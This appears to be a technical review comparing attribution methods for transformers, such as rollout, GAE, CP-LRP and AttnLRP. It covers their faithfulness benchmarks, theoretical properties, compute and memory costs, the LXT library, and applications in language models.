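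On the wafer maps, the ranking depends on what replaces the removed pixels. With blurring instead of zeros, rollout falls from first place to third of four, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM comes first. Jia and colleagues defend zeros for this dataset because zero is the value of the background outside the wafer, so setting a pixel to zero removes the evidence. A blur mixes in neighbouring pixels and may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise. Rollout's sparse maps pick out small spots, which a blur removes least thoroughly. This defence is reasonable for wafers but doesn't carry over to photographs, where black isn't a neutral value.

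Researchers have tried to reduce the problem by using the area between two curves, a measure Achtibat and colleagues take from Blücher and colleagues and from Brocki and Chung. Suppose an image has a cat logit of 6, of which 5 comes from the half the map ranks higher and 1 from the other half. Blacking out either half lowers the logit by another 2 points because the picture looks odd. Removing the top half therefore leaves −1, and removing the bottom half leaves 3. The difference is 4, the same as it would be without the extra damage, when the logits would be 1 and 5. A test that removes only the top half would attribute the full 7-point drop to the map's choice, including the 2 points of extra damage.

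For the ImageNet results from 2020, the same subtraction (negative score minus positive score) gives 37.1 for hybrid rollout and 33.1 for rollout, but only 1.6 for LRP carried to the pixels. A random order would give about zero, so that LRP map contained almost no usable ranking, which can't be seen from its negative score of 43.49 alone.

Subtraction removes only the damage that both orders share. Suppose one large black hole lowers the score by 3 points, and scattered specks covering the same area lower it by 1. In the example above, a map with a compact top half then leaves scores of −2 and 4. The difference rises from 4 to 6, although the evidence in each half is the same. The method can therefore still rate a map higher because of its shape.

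Another way to avoid blanks is to fill the gap with values the model computes on a real input. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that does this, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests rankings of a model's internal parts, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. The highest-ranked parts keep their values, and all others get the values they have on a contrasting input with a different correct answer. However, mixing two runs can still put the model in a state that neither input would produce.

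The four models range from GPT-2 small (2019) to Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The new method, which learns a ranking of the model's parts by gradient descent on many examples of a task, significantly outperformed every baseline, including AttnLRP. Rollout wasn't included, and it doesn't score feed-forward layers. The result shows that AttnLRP's ranking can be improved, but it concerns the parts that matter across a whole task, so it doesn't establish which method gives the best heatmap of a single input.

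Arora and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's main score, the area under a single curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the curve has to climb from 0 to 1 as the last half of the parts is added back. The area also depends mostly on large sets of parts, so finding the few parts that matter most adds little to a method's score. Image tests that average over 10% to 90% of the pixels have a similar weakness, since the very top of the ranking hardly affects the result.

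### Object outlines and marked answers

Overlap with an outline avoids the replacement problem, but it measures plausibility, which is agreement with what people would point to. A faithful map can score badly even when the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognises a dog by its face, which fills a quarter of the outlined area, a map of the face alone gets an overlap of 0.25, while a map of the whole animal gets 1.

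Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether a map should contain all of an object's pixels or only the few places that decide the label, and said they aimed to do well on the benchmarks the field accepted. Their mIoU results show that hybrid rollout outlines objects better than rollout does, which is useful for locating objects whether or not the map is faithful.

Plausibility and faithfulness came apart in a second experiment by Jia and colleagues, on photographs of industrial products with marked defects. Rollout on the ViT had the best overlap with the defects of all four pairings, 0.244 against at most 0.141. It also had the worst deletion score, 0.770 against at most 0.671. Since a ViT may differ from the other models in how it reacts to missing pixels, the comparison with RISE on the same ViT is more telling:

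| Map of the same ViT | Overlap with the defect (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.244 | 0.770 | 0.855 |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.656 | 0.792 |

RISE covers the defects only half as well but does better in deletion. Rollout again does better in insertion, so even the two perturbation tests give different results for which map is more faithful. Jia and colleagues trained each model only once for this experiment and call it exploratory.

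Marked answers in text have the same limitation. AtMan, a method that suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time and records the change in the output, had the highest overlap with the marked answers of any method on Mixtral, at 0.83. In the perturbation test with film reviews on LLaMA 2-7B, it scored −0.20, slightly below chance. A method can evidently be good at finding an answer stated in the text and still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole review, though these two results come from different models and tasks.

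The subject of a verb is a better target, because grammar makes the verb's form depend on it and Arras and colleagues counted only sentences that the model got right. Even so, one of their four metrics failed. Under that metric, the subject should have a positive score and every other token should have a negative score or zero. Random scores are right about half the time, but CP-LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit were right only 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric's assumption is wrong. That is plausible, since other words can also hint at the right verb form, but their main evidence is that methods that did well on the other metrics did badly on this one.

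## Does conserving relevance make a map correct?

Conservation determines what a map's scores add up to, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. Two maps can rank the tokens in opposite orders and still have the same sum. Conservation is still useful because scores that add up to an unknown total are hard to interpret.

### What a correct sum is good for

Achtibat and colleagues value conservation because it gives the scores a scale. If the logit is 8 and a word has a relevance of 2, the word accounts for a quarter of the logit. For Nishankar and colleagues, this separates a relevance map from a heuristic, because the map breaks the prediction into parts instead of only ranking pixels.

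Sums of relevance over groups of tokens, such as the share that Voita and colleagues measured for a translation's source sentence, also depend on conservation.

When conservation fails, the error can differ between parts of the network. For the head that read 5 and −1, Gradient × Input gave a total relevance of 3.77 for an output of 2.6, but with the attention weights swapped it gave 0.23 for an output of 1.4. If a model added the outputs of two such heads, the first would get about 16 times as much relevance as the second, although its output is less than twice as large. Ali and colleagues warned that some heads may be over-represented in this way.

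AttnLRP doesn't fully conserve relevance, because learned biases and the softmax absorb some of it. Many decompositions conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues consider one faithful only if it also approximates the original function as closely as possible.

### Many maps have the same sum

A map that gives each of an image's 196 patches the same share of the logit conserves relevance but contains no information about the image. In a less trivial example, the shares add up to 3 under all three ways of splitting the product 0.6 × 5 compared earlier, but the attention weight's share ranges from 0 to 1.5.

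Integrated Gradients leaves the same freedom. It moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual input. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied the method inside BERT's layers, where this property serves the same purpose as conservation in LRP. It scored the attention and feed-forward parts separately, combined the results, and compared them with scores computed for the whole layer at once. Both sets of scores sum to one after normalisation, but how well they agreed depended mainly on the baseline for the attention part.

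On images, how closely the pixel relevance sums to the logit seems to have little to do with whether the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to Swin-B without new rules, the pixel relevance summed to 3.08 times the logit, and the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 98% of images. With their own rules, the sum was 0.77 times the logit, and the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 96% of images. On EfficientViT-B1, their rules kept only 0.13 of the logit at the pixels, and the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 96% of images. They attribute the missing relevance to the γ-rule in the first layers.

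This doesn't prove that the sum is irrelevant, because the test is easy. The objects in these pictures are large and centred, so a fixed blob in the middle of the image would also pass most of the time.

### One function, two maps

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Sundararajan et al. (2017) showed that LRP can violate it when a network's activation functions are rearranged. You et al. found a simpler violation in AttnLRP's rule for products.

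The function y = x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, then multiplies the result by x₃. Splitting relevance equally between the factors at each multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then passes 6 to each of its factors. If a network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the same rule gives 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others.

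| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, x₁x₂ first | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, x₂x₃ first | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out or Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both versions of equal splitting conserve relevance exactly, but they disagree about whether x₁ or x₃ matters most. This is because halving relevance at every product makes an input's score depend on how many products lie between it and the output. Gradient × Input instead follows the chain rule, which gives the same derivative regardless of the order of multiplication.

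If AttnLRP treated the three-way product as one operation, its rule for a product of N factors would give 8 to each input. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, passing relevance through larger attention blocks in one step, but leave it for future work.

The positive-only rule has a similar problem with linear layers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1, one layer computes h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and the next layer adds them. The result is 2x₁, so x₂ has no effect. If we merge the two layers into one, the rule correctly gives 2 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. If we keep them separate, h₁ and h₂ each get 1, and the rule passes h₁'s share to x₁ and h₂'s share to x₂, so each input gets 1. The proportional rule gives 2 and 0 in both cases. The γ-rule lies between the two, so its result also depends on whether the layers are merged.

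A defender of LRP could answer that the method explains the steps of a computation, and that different steps should have different explanations. That seems fair if x₁x₂ stands for something the network uses elsewhere. It is less convincing when engineers choose the order of multiplication only for speed, as they do in linear attention.

### Two equivalent attention networks

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the layer computes QKᵀV. It can multiply QKᵀ first, which is faster for short sequences, or KᵀV first, which is faster for long ones. You et al. built one network for each order, with the same weights. The networks classified MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The table shows how well the two networks' maps correlate with each other and with leave-one-out (LOO), which sets one pixel at a time to zero.

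| Method | Between the two networks | With LOO, one network | With LOO, other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP produces similar but clearly different maps for networks that give the same output for every image. Integrated Gradients passes the invariance test perfectly, but its maps correlate negatively with LOO, so implementation invariance doesn't make a map correct either.

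The negative correlation may be partly an artefact. You et al. divided each map by its own sum before comparing them, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of the correlation. Dividing by a positive sum has no effect on it.

Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, so they can't be reordered and the test doesn't carry over directly. You et al. say only that standard attention may also violate invariance.

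### A shift that the softmax ignores

The softmax rule's relevances also change when the same constant is added to every matching score, even though the model's output does not. In the head that reads 5 and −1, raising the matching scores from 0.405 and 0 to 1.405 and 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged but, as shown earlier, moves the scores' relevances from 0.29 and 0 to about 1.01 and −0.72. The total is still 0.29, so checking the sum would not reveal the change. The documentation of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, says that its relevance scores show "exactly how important each neuron is", which is too strong a claim, at least for matching scores.

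However, the shift can leave the heatmap over the tokens unchanged. Suppose the extra 1 comes from a learned bias in the key map, and the query is 1. The first key is then 1.405, of which 0.405 comes from the token. The product rule gives this key half of 1.01, and the ε-rule passes the token its proportional part, about 0.15, which is the same amount it received without the shift. The second key consists entirely of bias, so its token still gets nothing, and the whole difference in relevance goes to the bias.

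The shift is therefore a problem for anyone who reads relevance inside the attention layer, but not necessarily for someone who looks only at the input. The order of multiplication, however, can change the input scores. CP-LRP avoids the shift because it sends no relevance to the matching scores.

### CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on BERT

You and colleagues then tested which version of LRP comes closer to LOO in a trained transformer. They used two 12-layer BERT-base models, one fine-tuned on short sentences from SST and the other on longer film reviews from IMDB. To compute LOO, they hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. They correlated each map with the LOO scores and averaged the correlations over the dataset.

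They also ran perturbation tests, removing single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB. The last column is the result of removing the least relevant tokens first minus the result of removing the most relevant first.

| Dataset and method | Correlation with LOO | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
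| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, rollout | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| SST, Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| SST, LOO | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, rollout | 0.04 | 1.38 | 2.85 | 1.47 |
| IMDB, Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 | −0.72 |
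| IMDB, LOO | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with LOO is more than twice AttnLRP's. On IMDB, the two are practically tied at a low level, which You and colleagues attribute to features being more correlated in longer texts. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But CP-LRP also drops the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison can't show which of the two changes helped.

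To locate the effect, they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in some layers only. Layer 12 is next to the output.

| Layers that use CP-LRP | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, perturbation difference | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, perturbation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
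| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the gain comes from the middle and late layers. Bypassing the softmax only in layers 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than bypassing it everywhere. Layer 10 is the best single layer to change, raising the correlation to 0.32. You et al. note that several of these layers have flatter attention, where they expect a local slope to be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

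The pattern is different on IMDB. Bypassing only the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and changing the first seven, eight or nine layers gives the highest value, 0.30. The evidence for the claim about middle and late layers therefore comes mostly from SST.

### How AttnLRP can still win perturbation tests

In Achtibat et al.'s tests on LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP. You et al. accept that CP-LRP is behind in perturbation tests, although their results show this only for SST, and by a small margin (0.83 to 0.79). Using AttnLRP in layer 1 and CP-LRP in all the others raises the difference to 0.98. They report no error bars.

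The two kinds of test can disagree because LOO removes one token from the full text, whereas a perturbation test keeps removing tokens. Suppose a review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "neat". Its positive logit is 4 as long as "superb" or "wonderful" remains, and "neat" adds 1. Removing only "superb" or only "wonderful" changes nothing, so the LOO scores for the three words are 0, 0 and 1. Another map gives them 2, 2 and 1.

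Removing tokens in LOO's order takes the logit from 5 to 4, then 4, then 0. Removing them in the other map's order takes it to 5, then 1, then 0. The second average is lower, so the other map scores better on the test, even though its correlation with LOO is −1.

The BERT results fit this explanation. On IMDB, where a long review can repeat its verdict many times, LOO's own ranking gets a perturbation difference of 3.14, less than half of what either LRP method achieves. Changing the last two layers there lowers the agreement with LOO but improves the perturbation result. (The blocks of 16 tokens also put LOO at a disadvantage, since it scored the tokens one by one.)

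The models also differ. About half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B came from its rule for gated layers, which BERT doesn't have. Perturbation tests also use only the order of the scores, while a correlation depends on their size, so a few tokens with very large scores can determine the correlation.

### Is leave-one-out the right standard?

LOO is an attractive reference because it measures a real change in the output and depends only on the function the network computes. But its scores need not add up to the output. In the review example they add up to 1, although the logit is 5. In the product of 2, 3 and 4 they add up to 72 for an output of 24, because removing any factor reduces the product to zero, so each factor scores 24. No map that conserves relevance could match either set of scores. You et al. avoid part of this problem by using correlations, which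 ignore scale, but a correlation can't recover the redundant words that LOO scores as zero.

LOO also depends on how one removes a token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for those interventions. You et al. concede that hiding tokens may take BERT outside its training distribution. BERT has learned to ignore masked padding at the end of a text, but a gap in the middle of a sentence is less familiar.

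Nishankar and colleagues tested Faithfulness Correlation, which compares the heatmap scores of masked regions with the change in the model's output. Over 118 combinations of model and method, its average stayed between −0.07 and 0.09, while its value for individual images typically varied by 0.23. They conclude that masking barely affects the robust models they tested, so the measure can't be used to tell good maps from bad ones. But a correlation can pick up even small changes, so noise must also play a part.

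They use Shapley values over image segments as the reference instead. A Shapley value averages a segment's effect over many orders of removal, so the values depend only on the function and add up to the change in the output. In the review example, with an empty review as the baseline, the Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1, which match the map that scored best in the perturbation test.

Nishankar and colleagues compared their method, which treats attention as CP-LRP does, with the Shapley values on 50 images. The rank correlations were 0.53 on Swin-T, 0.53 on PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. They didn't include AttnLRP, so the results don't show which of the two ways of treating attention is better. Shapley values also require inputs with many segments missing at once, which look even less like training data than an input with one gap.

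### Evidence from other models

You et al. tested only BERT and a small linear-attention network. Achtibat et al. don't appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with LOO on a large language model.

The closest evidence comes from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who published RelP shortly before the dispute began. Their reference was activation patching, which replaces the output of one internal component with its value on a second prompt and measures the effect. They tested eight models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving another an object, with the two people's names swapped within each pair.

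RelP holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, but its results for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large still had a correlation of 0.956 with those of activation patching. The version that uses ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006. A method can therefore block relevance at the softmax and still predict the effects of interventions on a larger model.

But RelP also holds the normalisation factors constant. That may explain most of the gain, since earlier work had attributed the gradient version's failures to layer normalisation. The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers, where the treatment of attention might matter more. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't try AttnLRP's softmax rule.

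## What do the maps cost in time, memory and code?

Leave-one-out and Shapley values are slow reference methods because they rerun the model each time part of the input is removed. Rollout needs a single forward pass, and GAE, CP-LRP and AttnLRP add one backward pass. For long texts, memory is often a tighter limit than time.

### Counting passes

| Method | Passes for one map |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 1 forward |
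| GAE, CP-LRP, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward |
| LOO, AtMan | 1 forward per token, plus 1 for the full input |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 2,000 forward |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 forward |

The settings for Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP come from Achtibat and colleagues, who ran KernelSHAP only on image models because it would have needed too much computation on large language models. The 4,000 masks come from Jia and colleagues' wafer tests.

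Rollout and GAE also multiply matrices across layers. For 32 layers and 4,096 tokens, this takes about 2 trillion multiplications, compared with roughly 30 trillion for the forward pass of a model with 7 billion parameters. Computing the row for only one token takes about half a billion if one starts from the top layer, because each step then multiplies a single row by a matrix. Attention flow, the maximum-flow alternative to rollout, takes so much more computation that Ali and colleagues report it for only two of their nine datasets.

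Perturbation becomes more competitive with GAE and LRP when maps are needed for many outputs. Each forward pass returns the logits of all classes, so the 197 passes that LOO needs on a ViT with 196 patches produce maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. GAE and LRP need a separate backward pass for each class. However, a single backward pass can compute the sum of several LRP maps, so Achtibat and colleagues could start the relevance at all tokens of a Mixtral answer at once.

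### Measured times

Ali and colleagues timed their methods on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. A prediction took 0.024 seconds on average. The last column below is each method's reported time plus the prediction time.

| Method | Reported time (s) | With the prediction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.0002 | 0.0242 |
| Rollout | 0.0004 | 0.0244 |
| CP-LRP | 0.012 | 0.036 |
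| CP-LRP's attention rule alone | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| GAE | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Rollout's 0.0004 seconds can't include the forward pass that produces the attention maps. The times for the gradient-based methods are also shorter than a prediction takes, so they probably exclude the forward pass too. CP-LRP takes 30 times as long as rollout on the reported times, but about 1.5 times as long when the prediction is added to both.

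CP-LRP is faster than Gradient × Input because it treats the attention weights as constants, so PyTorch doesn't have to compute gradients for the softmax, the queries or the keys in the backward pass. Oddly, a prediction took longer than a backward pass, which usually involves at least as much arithmetic. Fixed overheads may take up most of the time on such short sentences, so these ratios may not hold for large models.

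Two methods with the same number of passes can also differ greatly in speed. Lee and Millan Arias measured this on ViT-B-16:

| Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |

AttnLRP was ten times slower than Gradient × Input, although both take one backward pass. The γ-rule is a likely reason, since it must separate positive from negative contributions, which takes several matrix products where a gradient needs one. On VGG16, an existing LRP library was about five times slower than a plain gradient map. Lee and Millan Arias think AttnLRP uses less memory than DynamicLRP because AttnLRP's software doesn't keep the whole computation graph.

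### Storing the attention maps

An attention map has an entry for every pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the input's length. LLaMA 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and accepts 4,096 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, its maps need

32 × 32 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 34 GB

The model's weights take up only about 14 GB. At 512 tokens, the length of the Wikipedia extracts in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, the maps shrink to about 0.5 GB. All the maps of the smallest ViT fit in 11 MB, so memory for the maps is mainly a problem for language models.

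Rollout doesn't require storing all the maps at once. Once the forward pass produces a layer's maps, one can average them over the heads, multiply the result into a running matrix and discard the maps. Memory use then peaks at about 1.1 GB for one layer's maps, plus 34 MB for the running matrix.

GAE can't start until the backward pass because it also needs the gradient at each map. Storing all the maps and their gradients would take 69 GB, but this is unnecessary in a model with only self-attention. The gradients arrive from the top layer down, so one can start with the row for the token of interest, multiply it by each layer's I + Ā in turn, and discard that layer's map and gradient after use. This shortcut doesn't work for GAE's cross-attention rules, which normalise matrices built up from the input.

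CP-LRP and AttnLRP don't combine attention maps into a heatmap. But an ordinary backward pass uses the maps to compute the gradients of the value vectors, so PyTorch keeps all 34 GB of maps in memory until the backward pass uses them.

### Fused attention kernels

Much current software avoids this overhead by never writing the maps to the GPU's main memory. A fused kernel such as FlashAttention computes the softmax and the product with V together, one block of tokens at a time. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used model library, describes FlashAttention-2 as working in small blocks in fast on-chip memory. In the backward pass, the kernel recomputes each block's attention weights.

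Rollout then has no stored maps to read. The simplest solution is to switch to the "eager" setting, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication without optimisation. Another is to keep the fused kernel and recompute the maps from the queries and keys, one layer at a time. Recomputing also works for GAE, because the gradient at a map is the gradient at the head's output multiplied by the transposed value matrix.

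Achtibat and colleagues did not use FlashAttention in their benchmark because LRP, too, needs access to the attention weights. That is true when a program applies the LRP rules explicitly, but the gradient formulation that Arras and colleagues introduced doesn't seem to need a stored attention map. CP-LRP needs only the gradient for the values, which a fused kernel returns anyway. For AttnLRP, one can halve that gradient and divide the gradients for the queries and keys by four, since their relevance passes through two matrix products.

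### Gradient checkpointing

A backward pass needs more than the attention maps. PyTorch normally keeps each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass reaches that layer. Gradient checkpointing keeps only a few of these results and recomputes the rest.

For example, one can divide a model with 64 layers into 8 blocks of 8 layers and store only the input to each block. When the backward pass reaches a block, the program reruns its 8 layers from the stored input, uses the results and discards them. At any time it holds at most 8 block inputs and the results of 8 layers, instead of the results of all 64. With N layers, blocks of about √N layers keep this total low, so memory grows as O(√N). The whole computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

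Achtibat and colleagues write that LRP's memory grows logarithmically with the number of layers, but their table gives the square root. The square root fits the two forward passes they count. Memory can grow logarithmically if checkpoints are nested inside the blocks, but many layers then have to run more than twice. LXT's documentation also gives the square root.

The same documentation gives LRP's computation as O(1) in the number of layers, which is misleading because a model with twice as many layers takes about twice as long to explain. In Achtibat and colleagues' table, O(1) means that LRP takes a fixed multiple of the computation for one forward pass, however long the input is. Perturbation takes O(N) computation in the number of tokens, but its extra memory is constant.

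The square root is also right only if a stored input takes about as much space as a layer's intermediate results. With plain attention and long texts, the input takes far less. For LLaMA 2-7B at 4,096 tokens, the input to a layer takes 34 MB and the layer's attention maps take 1.1 GB. Storing the input to every layer (1.1 GB in total) and recomputing one layer at a time therefore takes less memory than using blocks of six layers, whose maps alone would take over 6 GB.

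### The LLaMA 2 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues compared the time, energy use and memory of AttnLRP with those of linear-time perturbation, which needs one forward pass per token. They explained single predictions of LLaMA 2-13B and 70B at lengths from 32 to 4,096 tokens, using four A100 GPUs with 40 GB each. They left GAE out of their plots because its results were in the same range as AttnLRP's.

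Perturbation needs less memory. It could handle the 70B model at the full 4,096 tokens, whereas AttnLRP exceeded the 160 GB available, even with checkpointing. The model's weights alone take about 140 GB in 16-bit numbers, which left little room for a backward pass. A method that is much faster in theory may therefore be unusable on the available hardware.

The energy costs are estimates based on an average of 130 watts per GPU and a price of $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for the four GPUs would cost about 8 cents an hour. If a forward pass took one second, perturbing 4,096 tokens would take 68 minutes and cost about 9 cents. AttnLRP with checkpointing would take a few seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent. Since the assumed power is the same for both methods, the cost is proportional to the running time and adds no independent evidence. The estimates leave out the price of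 the GPUs.

AttnLRP's memory use may be lower today. The benchmark used LXT's original, explicit implementation with plain attention, and both have more economical replacements.

### Hooks, detach() calls and custom rules

Rollout takes the least code. A hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever a given layer runs, can copy each attention map without changing the model. GAE also needs the gradients with respect to those maps, plus additional update rules for models with cross-attention.

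CP-LRP requires adding detach() calls to the model, either by editing its code or by patching it at run time. Each edit is short, but the code for the affected layers differs between model families.

Explicit rules take the most work. In LXT's explicit mode, every operation has a replacement that gives the same result in the forward pass but returns relevance instead of a gradient in the backward pass. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* offers source code for LLaMA 2, T5 and Mixtral 8x7B with all PyTorch operations replaced this way. DynamicLRP applies its rules to the computation graph, so it doesn't need separate code for each model.

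The explicit mode is slower partly because the rules for neighbouring layers include steps that cancel out. If a neuron with a value of 5 lies between two linear layers, the ε-rule for the upper layer multiplies by 5, and the rule for the lower layer divides by 5. LXT's efficient mode, which uses Arras and colleagues' formulation, skips both steps. It passes a modified gradient down through the network and multiplies it by the input once, at the end.

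### What LXT supports

The efficient mode takes a few lines of code. In LXT's *Quickstart*, one call replaces the relevant functions in the model's code. The user then runs an ordinary forward and backward pass and computes Gradient × Input for each token. Gradient checkpointing is optional.

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the description of release 2.1, lists these models:

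| Model family | Status |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, Vision Transformers | Supported |
| GPT-2 | Supported, but works best with contrastive explanations |
| Qwen 3 | Experimental, with relevance skewed towards the first token |

The developers will maintain only the efficient mode. LXT's partial list of models for this mode doesn't include T5 or Mixtral. Repeating the Mixtral test, where AttnLRP had its clearest lead over CP-LRP, may therefore require the unmaintained mode.

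GPT-2 needs special treatment because most of its logits are negative, which can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. LXT's developers suggest starting the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and −1/N for all others, where N is the number of possible tokens. They say this works well but have no benchmark for it. Users can instead change a setting to switch to CP-LRP, which did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 in Arras and colleagues' tests.

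For ViTs, LXT has no γ-rule of its own and relies on Zennit, a more general LRP library. The *Quickstart* example tries 15 combinations of γ values, with a forward and backward pass for each, and the user judges the heatmaps by eye. Achtibat and colleagues' search gave 0.25 for the convolution and 0.05 for the linear layers outside attention in all three of their ViTs. These values are a reasonable starting point for tuning other models.

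LXT also works with models whose weights are compressed to 4 bits, which reduces Mixtral 8x7B to about 30 GB. It still computes relevance in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but keeps only two or three significant digits. Achtibat and colleagues list how such compression affects the relevance scores as an open question.

LXT's developers tested release 2.1 with version 4.52.4 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. A later version of Transformers could break LXT's patch by changing the functions that the patch replaces. LXT has a BSD licence, which normally allows commercial use, but according to its licence note, LRP is a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes.

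## What have relevance scores been used for in large language models?

Researchers have used relevance scores to find the neurons behind a prediction, steer a model while it generates text, protect parameters during further training and study prompts. Most of these uses rely on the scores that LRP assigns to neurons in every layer during a single backward pass to the input. The scores of an attention head's outputs can also be added up to get the head's relevance, as Voita and colleagues did for translation models. GAE scores only attention weights and tokens, so it can't single out a neuron in a feed-forward layer. CP-LRP can, but unlike AttnLRP, it passes no relevance to the queries and keys.

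An application of relevance scores can work even if the scores are poor, because a similar intervention with other scores might have helped just as much. The most informative control replaces relevance with a simpler score and keeps everything else the same.

### The neuron behind "Arctic"

Achtibat and colleagues looked for influential neurons in Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model continues with "Arctic". They ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers by their AttnLRP relevance for this word, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

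The sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated the neuron most were about cold weather and low temperatures. Running AttnLRP again, this time from the neuron's activation instead of a logit, highlighted the words responsible.

To learn which words the neuron promotes, they compared its outgoing weights with each word's output vector. "Freezing" scored 1.07, "Arctic" 0.76 and "skiing" 0.55. The feed-forward layer multiplies the outgoing weights by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the token's vector, so an activation of 5 would add about 3.8 to the logit of "Arctic", ignoring the later layers and the final normalisation.

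The model continues the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and" with "sweets", and the most relevant neuron for this prompt was neuron 5687 in layer 18. Achtibat and colleagues switched off neuron 3948, strongly amplified neuron 5687 and gave the model the prompt "Ice bears live in the". The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert".

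The edit shows that neuron 5687 can push the text towards sweets. It is weaker evidence that neuron 3948 was responsible for "Arctic", because amplifying neuron 5687 might have changed the continuation by itself. A direct test would switch off only neuron 3948 and compare the fall in the "Arctic" logit with that neuron's relevance.

A few chosen examples also can't show how often the top-ranked neuron matters, how often such edits fail or what else they damage. Achtibat and colleagues didn't try a simpler score here, such as each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight towards "Arctic", as in the calculation above. That score might have found the same neuron without LRP.

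### How closely RelP matches real patching

Activation patching gives one component at a time its value from a second prompt, which takes a forward pass for each component. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with attribution patching:

(x′ − x) · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the component's activation on the original prompt, x′ is its activation on the second prompt, and L is the measured output. RelP, a method by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradient with the component's relevance divided by its activation. Both methods estimate the effects of all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

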